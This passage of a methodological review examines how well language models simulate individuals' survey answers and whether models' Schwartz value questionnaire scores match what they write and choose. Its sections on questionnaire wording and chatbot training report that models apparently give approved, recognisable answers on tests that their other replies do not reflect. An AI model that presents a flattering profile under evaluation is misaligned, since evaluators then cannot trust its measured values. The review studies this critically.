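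Fine-tuning, which means training a model further on human answers, made GPT-4.1's answers vary more like people's without making them more accurate for individuals. In the Megastudy, fine-tuning it on participants' earlier answers raised the typical spread from 63% of the human spread to 93%. But its recovery of the person-by-item signal fell from 4.3 percentage points to 1.7, and its average answers moved further from the human ones. In Twin-2K-500, fine-tuning GPT-4.1-mini reduced recovery of this signal from 5.7 points to 0.5. A researcher who checked only the dispersion ratio would have preferred the fine-tuned GPT-4.1, even though it was worse at telling people apart.

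Fine-tuning can also appear to work because the test questions come from experiments the model was trained on. Another version of Socrates explained 7.6% of the variation in the experiments it was trained on, but only 0.7% in the 40 new ones. GPT-4o-mini, with no such training, explained 1.8% in the new experiments. Researchers have to withhold entire studies from training to claim that a model can predict people's answers to new questions.

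### Digital twins at 88%

These results seem to contradict some well-known successes. In *Twin-2K-500*, Toubia, Gui and colleagues (2025) built "digital twins" of 2,058 Americans who had spent about two and a half hours answering roughly 500 questions. The personas included demographics and tests of personality, reasoning and economic preferences. The researchers withheld from the personas the answers to a set of classic experiments on judgement and a survey of purchase decisions, then asked the participants those questions again in a final round.

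The twins had an accuracy of 71.7%, while people matched their own earlier answers with an accuracy of 81.7%. Toubia and colleagues divide the first figure by the second and report that the twins reached about 88% of human consistency. Random guessing had an accuracy of 59.2%, or 72% on this scale. When Ahn and colleagues reconstructed the scoring, the twins scored 89%, which confirms the reported result. In the same reconstruction, a baseline that ignores the person and predicts each item's mean answer scored 93%.

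Ratios of this kind can also mislead because people's consistency is not the upper limit. A model could in principle exceed 100%, since one that exactly predicted the persistent part of every answer would predict the second round better than the participants' own first answers do.

The twins sometimes failed to match people because they gave better answers. In one experiment, people see a high or a low number before estimating how many African countries belong to the United Nations, and that number influences their estimates. The twins showed no such effect, because 98.8% of them gave the correct answer, 54. About 45% of people refused a hypothetical vaccine that carried a smaller risk of death than the disease, compared with 4% of twins. Adding personal details will not make a model reproduce such mistakes if it still uses its own knowledge to answer.

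### Agents built from interviews

*Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024) reports a similar ratio but provides stronger evidence. An AI interviewed 1,052 Americans for about two hours each about their life story, work, family and political views. The researchers put each person's full transcript into the prompt and had GPT-4o answer the core questions of the General Social Survey as that person. It chose the participant's own answer 68.9% of the time. Participants repeated their own answers 81.3% of the time two weeks later, so the model was about 85% as accurate as the participants were at reproducing their own answers. With only demographic facts in the prompt, that ratio was 71%.

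Park and colleagues have since revised the paper. The new version uses Claude Opus 5.5 and drops 27 survey questions that resembled questions in the interview. It also adds a comparison with the most common answer to each question, which is the equivalent of the item-mean baseline when only exact matches count.

| Source of the predictions | Exact matches |
|---|---|
| The commonest answer for everyone | 59.3% |
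| Interview | 69.4% |
| Interview and other survey answers | 72.8% |
| The person's own answers two weeks apart | 79.5% |

Interviews closed half of the gap between the accuracy of always giving the most common answer and people's own consistency, and the combined personas closed two thirds. Another test compared each simulated person with a generic simulation that had no information about anyone. Agents given demographic facts agreed with the generic simulation 75% of the time and with the real person 61% of the time. Agents given interviews and survey answers responded as particular people, agreeing with the generic simulation 64% of the time and with the real person 73% of the time.

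The 85% and the 88% don't mean the same thing, although both compare a model with people's own consistency. In Twin-2K-500, the average answer earns partial credit whenever it is close to the person's answer, and most of the withheld questions have little to do with the persona. In the General Social Survey, the model has to name the exact option, and the persona often bears directly on the question. For 200 participants, Park and colleagues used a model to check whether the interview contained the answer to each question. By this measure, the interview stated the answer 10.5% of the time and at least implied it 41.4% of the time. The figures were much higher for facts, such as whether someone has a supervisor, than for social and moral attitudes, where the interview stated or implied the answer only 24% of the time.

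Retrieving answers from the transcript doesn't explain all of the interviews' advantage. On questions whose answers the transcript neither stated nor implied, agents given interviews were still five points more accurate than agents given demographic facts. Accuracy fell only from 69.4% to 67.1% when the researchers removed a random 80% of each two-hour interview's transcript.

The results for personality are good, but the correlations alone make them easy to overrate. The combined personas' scores on five personality traits correlated with participants' own at 0.86. Demographic personas reached 0.73, even though their average error of 0.65 points was the same as the error from giving everyone the sample average. The combined personas reduced the error to 0.47, while participants differed from their own earlier scores by 0.30.

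Richer personas, including those based on two-hour interviews about people's lives, apparently did not help the model predict choices in five economic games, in which participants could share money, trust a stranger or contribute to a common fund. On a scale from 0 to 1, the agents' average errors were 0.27 to 0.29, about the same as the 0.28 from predicting the average choice for everyone. People's own choices differed by 0.21 between rounds.

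### Evidence closest to values

None of the results so far directly concerns Schwartz's values. Twin-2K-500 tests judgements, purchases and a few policy attitudes, while Park and colleagues test attitudes, facts, personality and economic choices. *ValueSim* (Du, Ye and colleagues, 2025) comes closer by using the World Values Survey, which covers religion, trust, morality, politics and what matters in life.

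The researchers used 232 of each participant's answers to write a backstory and withheld 58 others. For each withheld question, the model produced three analyses of the person, covering beliefs and reasoning, emotions, and habits of behaviour. A last prompt combined them into one answer. The researchers tested this on 100 people with four models. The best, DeepSeek-V3, chose the person's exact answer 50.4% of the time, compared with 43.7% when it received the 232 answers as a plain list and 46.5% when it received only the three most relevant ones. On the questions grouped as core values, it scored 53.1% with the full method, 49.5% with the plain list and 46.6% with the three most relevant answers.

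Du and colleagues show that this prompting method works better than two others, but their only other comparison is with chance, at 19.4%, which is too low a baseline. In *Synthetic Personalities* (2026), Kinzinger and Hartmann found that a model with no persona answers many survey questions correctly because most people choose the same option. The survey Du and colleagues used also covers 66 countries, so a model could gain accuracy from the usual answers in each country. The fairest comparison would be the most common answer in the participant's own country. Without it, we can't tell how much of the 50.4% accuracy comes from information about the individual.

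The improvement may not come from the backstories themselves. When the researchers kept the three analyses but replaced the story with the original answers, accuracy rose slightly for DeepSeek-V3 (from 51.1% to 51.9%) and Llama 3.1 8B but fell for the other two models. More information about the person improved accuracy for all four, and most of the gain came from roughly the first 100 answers.

*Silicon Sampling via Cross-Survey Transfer* (Ku, Liu and colleagues, 2026) includes the comparisons that ValueSim lacks, but it covers political attitudes. The researchers gave three open models five demographic facts about each respondent to a Taiwanese election survey, along with 28 of that person's answers, and had the models predict 14 others. The prompts also included the overall distribution of answers to each question, which showed the most common answer.

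| Method | Exact matches |
|---|---|
| Commonest answer | 46.6% |
| Regression on demographic facts | 47.0% |
| Gemma3 27B | 47.6% |
| gpt-oss 120B | 51.3% |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 52.1% |
| Random forest | 58.3% |

A random forest is a standard machine-learning method that combines many decision trees. It received the same facts and answers as the language models, but also learned from about 960 other respondents who had answered the target questions. Ku and colleagues emphasise that Qwen reached roughly 90% of the forest's accuracy without any such training. However, compared with always predicting the most common answer, Qwen gained 5.5 points and the forest 11.7, so Qwen's gain was a little under half of the forest's.

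The topic mattered here too. The language models matched the forest on which party would best improve welfare (67% against 66%), an opinion that follows closely from party loyalty. But they averaged 23% against the forest's 56% on whether Taiwan should move towards independence or unification. Every target question had at least one related question in the persona, so this tests inference from related attitudes. Predictions would probably be worse without those related questions.

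### Testing a model on people's own PVQ answers

Some researchers have collected real people's answers to Schwartz's questionnaires alongside other information about them, but for other purposes. *On Predicting Personal Values of Social Media Users using Community-Specific Language Features* (2020) predicts the questionnaire scores of Facebook users in Singapore from their posts, using methods that predate today's chatbots. *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles* (2026) collected answers to the 57-item PVQ-RR from 959 American adults and used the resulting profiles to tailor a model's replies to each person, so the model received the profiles as input instead of predicting them.

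*EAVIT* (2025) starts from 20 real people's answers to ten Schwartz items. Simulated versions of these people wrote about 20 social topics, and a second program identified the values in the texts. The paper describes the recovered values as the simulated people's "value presets". If the simulations already had those values, the test shows that a model can express a profile consistently, but not that it can predict an unknown one. In *AI and My Values* (2026), a chatbot inferred people's values from weeks of casual conversation, but the study examines how the participants judged its portrait of them. People may find a portrait convincing because it would fit almost anyone.

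None of these studies has a current language model predict a person's withheld PVQ answers and then scores the deviations. We therefore have to rely on results for attitudes and economic choices, which suggest different conclusions. Values may be easier to predict than choices in a game, because people reveal their values in many of their opinions, and a persona is likely to include some of those opinions. But the near-zero correlations within countries in the European Social Survey suggest that a persona with only background facts will probably help little. The exact percentages are unlikely to apply to PVQ value scores. Each score averages several items and so contains less random variation than a single answer, which should raise the limit of what a model can explain. Most of the evidence also comes from Americans.

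The 57 items of the PVQ-RR would allow two versions of the missing test. In the easier version, the researcher shows the model a person's answers to two of the three items for each value and withholds the third. The item-mean baseline is too weak here, because the person's answers to the two visible items help predict the third. If the three items correlate at 0.4, the average of two correlates with the third at 0.4 / √0.7 = 0.48, which explains 23% of the variance between people. A language model would have to explain more than that to add anything.

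In the harder version, the researcher withholds all three items for a value, so the model has to infer, say, a person's concern for tradition from their answers on conformity, security and stimulation. A model that has learned the value circle should do fairly well for people whose priorities follow it. People who put tradition first and stimulation second are more informative, since a model that relies on the circle will get them wrong. In both versions, the researcher should centre the human and predicted profiles in the same way, using only the visible items to calculate each person's average. Including the withheld answers in that average would leak information about them. Repeating the questionnaire a few weeks later would show how much of each person's profile was stable enough to predict.

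## Checking questionnaire answers against what the model writes and chooses

Psychologists trust questionnaires such as the PVQ because people's scores help predict their behaviour. Yehudai and colleagues, summarising this research, write that values and behaviour influence each other, since people seek out situations that suit their values and the choices they make there strengthen those values. Psychologists also treat consistent answers as a sign of a lasting disposition. Someone who identifies with all four benevolence portraits today will probably still care about others next month.

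A model's answers may not support either conclusion. Most portraits make it obvious which value they describe, and a model trained to be helpful and harmless has learned which answers people approve of. It could rate the kind portraits high and the greedy ones low, giving a consistent and likeable profile, without favouring kindness when it gives advice. To check this, researchers have to compare its answers mainly with what it does outside questionnaires. Yehudai and colleagues compared them mainly with other questionnaires.

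### Linking replies to people's values

The comparison needs replies whose connection to values is known. In *Value Portrait*, Han, Choi and colleagues (2025) started with 104 real queries, drawn from messages to chatbots, letters to the advice column Dear Abby, and posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. GPT-4o wrote five different replies to each query, 520 in all.

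Annotators can label each reply with the value it expresses, but Han and colleagues distrusted this method because of a test they ran on two older datasets labelled this way. They had people rate how similar the texts were to their own thoughts, then checked whether each text appealed most to those who held the labelled value. Only 5% of the items in one dataset and 10% in the other passed.

They therefore had 681 people complete PVQ-21 and rate replies from 1 to 6 by how similar each was to their own thoughts. About 46 people rated each reply. They tagged a reply "power" if its ratings had a correlation of at least 0.30 with the raters' power scores. Nobody had to judge what a reply meant, and one reply could have several tags.

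### Questionnaire answers and the probability of replies

In *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior*, Song and colleagues used these replies to test eight open models from the Gemma, Qwen and GPT-OSS families. The models rated the PVQ-40 and PVQ-21 portraits in the usual way. For each query, the researchers calculated the probability that the model would continue with each of the five replies, word for word, instead of having it rate or write anything.

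The probability of a whole reply is the product of the probabilities of its tokens (words or pieces of words), so its logarithm is a sum:

log P(reply) = log P(first token) + log P(second token) + …

To score each value, the researchers averaged the log-probabilities of the replies tagged with that value, first within each query and then across queries. This gave a ranking of the ten values to compare with the ranking from each questionnaire.

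The rankings from PVQ-40 and PVQ-21 correlated at 0.74 on average. The rankings from the replies correlated with those from PVQ-40 at only 0.31 on average, ranging from 0.72 for Qwen2.5-72B to −0.08 for Qwen3-30B, and with those from PVQ-21 at 0.28. The methods agreed more about the top of the ranking, with benevolence replies the most probable in seven of the eight models. In all eight, power ranked higher among the replies than on PVQ-40, and hedonism ranked lower.

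PVQ-21 is a shortened PVQ-40, so the 0.74 mainly shows that models answer similar portraits similarly. That makes 0.74 a demanding standard for two measures as different as these. Knowing how closely the two rankings agree in people would help, but most raters saw only eight queries, too few to build a profile for each rater.

Song and colleagues also tested whether items for the same value receive similar scores. They calculated the share of the variation between item scores that is explained by which value each item measures. Some variation would be explained by chance, especially in a short questionnaire, so the table includes the share expected if the value labels were shuffled.

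| Scores | Variation explained by the value | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|
| Models' ratings of PVQ-40 portraits | 53% | 23% |
| Models' ratings of reworded portraits | 43% | 23% |
| Models' probabilities for the replies | 4% | 4% |
| People's ratings of the replies | 8% | 2% |

The consistency of the models' questionnaire answers disappeared in their replies. But the drop from 53% to 4% exaggerates the problem, because even people's ratings reached only 8% (last row), using tags derived from other people's data. The models still did worse than people, since their probabilities scored no better than chance with the same tags.

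### Recognising what an item measures

To explain the difference, the researchers asked the models whether each item measures a given value. They scored the answers with F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and is high only if a model finds most of the correct matches and claims few false ones. The average was 0.69 for PVQ-40 and 0.72 for PVQ-21, but 0.09 for the replies. Always answering yes would score about 0.18 on PVQ-40 and 0.1 on the replies, so the models recognise the values in the portraits well but do no better on the replies than if they always said yes.

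To test whether recognising an item determines a model's answer, Song and colleagues rewrote all 40 portraits to make the values less obvious. One original portrait describes someone who believes that people should care for nature. The new version describes someone who sorts the recycling, cycles when possible and gives money to groups that replant forests. Consistency fell from 53% to 43%, but it declined in only five of the eight models, and the change was not statistically significant (p = 0.078). The result was clearer in a parallel test on a personality questionnaire, where consistency fell from 49% to 24% and declined in every model.

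The rewriting was a weak test for the PVQ because models still recognised most of the values: F1 fell only from 0.70 to 0.63. The new portraits may also measure the values less well. For example, one security portrait about wanting things organised and clean became a description of someone who labels every jar in the kitchen. People, too, might answer this less consistently. However, agreement between PVQ-40 and the replies rose from 0.31 to 0.42 with the new wording, as one would expect if obvious wording leads models to give approved answers.

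Comparing models before and after the training that turns them into chatbots gives further support. In four pairs of models, this training raised the consistency of answers to the original portraits from 42% to 61% on average, but left it at 45% for the reworded ones. It also raised the questionnaire scores for benevolence and universalism by about a point each, while the reply scores, averaged over these two values and the personality trait of agreeableness, did not change. Four pairs is a small sample, but this is the pattern we would expect if the training taught models to give approved answers.

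One earlier result seems to contradict this explanation. When Han and colleagues had 44 models rate the replies instead of calculating probabilities, the ratings for each value were very consistent, with a Cronbach's alpha of 0.76 to 0.96. But the analysis treated each model as a respondent, and models that give high ratings to everything would produce a high alpha for any set of items. Alpha also grows with the number of items. Power has 64 tagged replies, so an average correlation of 0.27 between them is enough for an alpha of 0.96.

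### How much weight the reply scores can bear

More than a third of Song and colleagues' 286 value tags could be accidental. With 46 raters, about 110 of the 5,200 combinations of reply and value would reach a correlation of 0.30 by chance, even if none were truly related. The researchers checked the tags by deriving them from some of the raters and testing them on the others. People identified more with replies whose tags matched their own PVQ-21 profile, but the partial correlation was only 0.06, so the link between people's questionnaire answers and these replies is real but very weak for any single reply.

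Length is a second difficulty, because every extra token lowers the summed log-probability. A reply of 50 tokens with an average log-probability of −2 scores −100, while one of 80 tokens with an average of −1.5 scores −120, even though its tokens are more probable on average. When the researchers used the average per token instead, agreement dropped from 0.31 to −0.04 with PVQ-40 and from 0.28 to −0.16 with PVQ-21. By either method, the questionnaire doesn't match the replies, but it remains unclear which values the replies favour.

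Neither method compares a reply with the other four replies to the same query. Replies tagged with power appear in 45 queries and replies tagged with self-direction in only nine, so a value can rank low just because its queries have replies that are hard to predict. Subtracting the average score of a query's five replies from each reply's score would remove this effect.

The replies are also fixed, and a model might never write anything like them. To check this, Song and colleagues had each model write ten replies of its own to every query, then ranked these and the five fixed replies together by probability. The best fixed reply had a median rank of 4 out of 15, which they take as reassurance. But its mean rank was 5.7, and it would have been 2.7 if the fixed replies were as probable as the model's own. For both Gemma models the median was 11, so all ten of the model's own replies were usually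 more probable than any fixed one. The method also needs access to token probabilities, so the study includes none of the leading commercial models.

Chetvergov and colleagues avoided the problem of fixed replies by using the same situations in three ways. The open models they tested rated each possible response separately, chose between responses in pairs, and wrote their own answers. Separate ratings predicted choices fairly well. In the 17 configurations with usable data, the model typically chose the response it had rated higher about 73% of the time, counting ties as half. Value profiles based on ratings had a median rank correlation of 0.73 with those based on choices, but only 0.43 with those based on free answers. PVQ-40 profiles had almost no correlation with those based on free answers (0.04, in 14 configurations).

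These results suggest that the gap does not come only from fixed replies. But the free-text profiles depend on a program that identifies values in each answer, and it found none in 47% of the answers. Other programs often ranked a different value first. No configuration met the study's standard for how many answers must receive a value, so Chetvergov and colleagues treat the free-text correlations as exploratory.

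### Personas that change ratings but not replies

A persona should change what a model writes as well as how it fills in a questionnaire. Song and colleagues gave seven of the models eight demographic personas, such as "You are a male", and measured how each persona shifted the model's ten centred value scores from its scores without a persona. For comparison, they calculated how the same demographic groups in the European Social Survey differ from the whole sample of 37,398 people.

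They compared the shifts using cosine similarity, which is 1 if the ten values shift in the same proportions as in people, 0 if the two patterns are unrelated and −1 if they are opposite.

| Persona | PVQ-40 | Replies |
|---|---|---|
| Male | 0.68 | −0.59 |
| Female | 0.06 | 0.62 |
| Aged 20–39 | 0.95 | −0.26 |
| Aged 80 or over | 0.89 | 0.05 |
| Right-wing | 0.70 | −0.69 |
| Left-wing | 0.86 | 0.65 |
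| Education below university | 0.53 | −0.40 |
| University education | 0.10 | 0.35 |
| *Average* | 0.60 | −0.03 |

On PVQ-40, every persona moved the answers at least slightly in the human direction, but the average shift was about three times as large as in people (0.67 compared with 0.20, relative to the spread of values in the starting profile). In one of the more extreme cases, the right-wing persona lowered universalism by 2.47 points, while right-wing Europeans are only 0.12 points below the average. Han and colleagues found similar exaggeration when GPT-4o rated the *Value Portrait* replies. Its left- and right-wing personas differed by 0.74 points on hedonism, compared with 0.03 in people.

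The reply scores shifted too, but overall the shifts did not resemble the human pattern. Song and colleagues call them incoherent because opposite personas have opposite signs in the last column. The published shifts suggest a simpler explanation. The male and female personas changed the reply scores in almost the same way (a cosine of 0.93), as did the right- and left-wing personas (0.92). All four made benevolence and universalism replies relatively more probable. Men and women differ from the overall average in opposite directions, so a shift shared by both personas has to produce opposite signs.

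Researchers can remove a shift that opposite personas share by subtracting one persona's profile from the other's. On PVQ-40, the difference between the male and female personas has a cosine of 0.66 with the difference between real men and women, even though the female persona alone scored 0.06. No one has yet done this subtraction for the replies, so although the study shows that a persona's main effect on them is not demographic, a smaller human-like difference could still exist.

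### Stated values and everyday choices

*Knowing But Not Doing* (January 2026) tests choices instead of writing, and tests people as well as models. Huang, Qin and colleagues collected 3,000 posts in which Reddit users ask for advice about work, money, education, relationships or ethics. GPT-4o and Qwen2.5 wrote an action for each of Schwartz's ten values, and the researchers arranged these into 15,000 questions with four options, each standing for a different value. Ten models answered the questions and PVQ-40. Fifty-five Americans completed PVQ-40 and then 120 of the scenarios, and the analysis uses the 47 who passed the attention checks.

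The researchers scored each value by how often respondents chose its action, then correlated these scores with the PVQ-40 scores across the ten values. The correlation was 0.41 for people and 0.32 for models. Huang and colleagues describe this as a gap between knowing and acting that people and models share.

With only ten values, the 95% intervals are roughly −0.30 to 0.83 for people and −0.39 to 0.79 for models, so there is no evidence that models are less consistent than people. The figures also appear to compare average profiles, which cannot show whether individuals act on their values. People who care more about power than others do might choose the power option more often, even if the average person's two rankings were unrelated. To test this, a researcher would have to correlate the two scores across people, separately for each value.

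The options themselves may explain part of the low correlation. In one question, a separated mother learns that her three-year-old is about to meet his father's new partner, although the parents had agreed to discuss this first. She can insist on being consulted in future, propose a meeting to clarify the agreement, focus on the boy's enjoyment, or remind the father of their family traditions. Someone devoted to tradition might well choose the meeting because it is more sensible. If the actions written for some values are usually more sensible, people will favour them whatever their own values. This would also explain why the models' choices correlated with one another at 0.99 or more, and with the average human choices at 0.99.

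The study's questionnaire was even easier than usual for models to recognize, because two of the five versions of the instructions identified it as a test of Schwartz's values.

In a second experiment, four models answered the same questions under two kinds of instruction. For value selection, they had to choose the action that best fits a named value. For value adoption, they had to answer as a person who strongly holds that value. Accuracy averaged 88.7% for selection and was somewhat lower for adoption. Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy fell the most, by 3.9 percentage points on average and by 6.6 for the value of achievement. On the questions that a model had answered correctly under selection, the decline reached 10 points in some cases.

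Huang and colleagues call this "role-play resistance", but the evidence for it is weak. The effect is small, and restricting the analysis to correct answers automatically enlarges it because some of those answers were lucky guesses. It is also doubtful whether the missing choices are errors. A person who cares deeply about achievement doesn't choose the most ambitious action in every situation, so a model that always did would be a caricature of such a person. The experiment does establish that identifying the action that fits a value is a different task from answering as someone who holds it, and that success at the first doesn't guarantee equal success at the second.

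### What to add before speaking of a model's values

*Do LLMs Have Values?* defines a model's values as a stable structure of preferences that appears in its judgements across diverse contexts. Survey answers alone can't show that a model has values in this sense, even with 150,000 queries per model, because they all come from one kind of task. Stable answers after an unrelated conversation don't show it either if the model is still answering the same questionnaire. A study that claims a model has values in this sense should add the following.

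1. Test the same values in something the model writes or chooses, using the same model version and persona as for the questionnaire. The situations should not name the value or mention that a test is taking place.
2. Give both tasks to people, and enough situations to each person to produce an individual profile. Without this comparison, a correlation of 0.3 could mean that the model is inconsistent or that the two tasks are only loosely related in everyone.
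3. Measure how repeatable each profile is. Suppose that questionnaire profiles correlate at 0.74 with a second version, but reply profiles from two equal sets of queries correlate at only 0.30. Even if both tasks reflected exactly the same priorities, the expected correlation between them would be √(0.74 × 0.30), or about 0.47.
4. Repeat the questionnaire with less obvious wording, and have people answer the new items as well. If consistency falls in the model but not in people, the original wording was probably helping the model.
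5. Score the replies in more than one way. For probabilities, report results with and without an adjustment for length, relative to other replies to the same query. For free text, have people label a sample, and report how many answers contain no identifiable value.
6. For personas, compare opposite groups with each other, and report the difference in both the questionnaire and the replies.

A study without these additions can still report that a model rates benevolence portraits above power portraits under stated prompts. That result is useful to anyone who wants simulated questionnaire answers, but someone choosing a chatbot to advise patients or employees needs evidence from the advice it gives.
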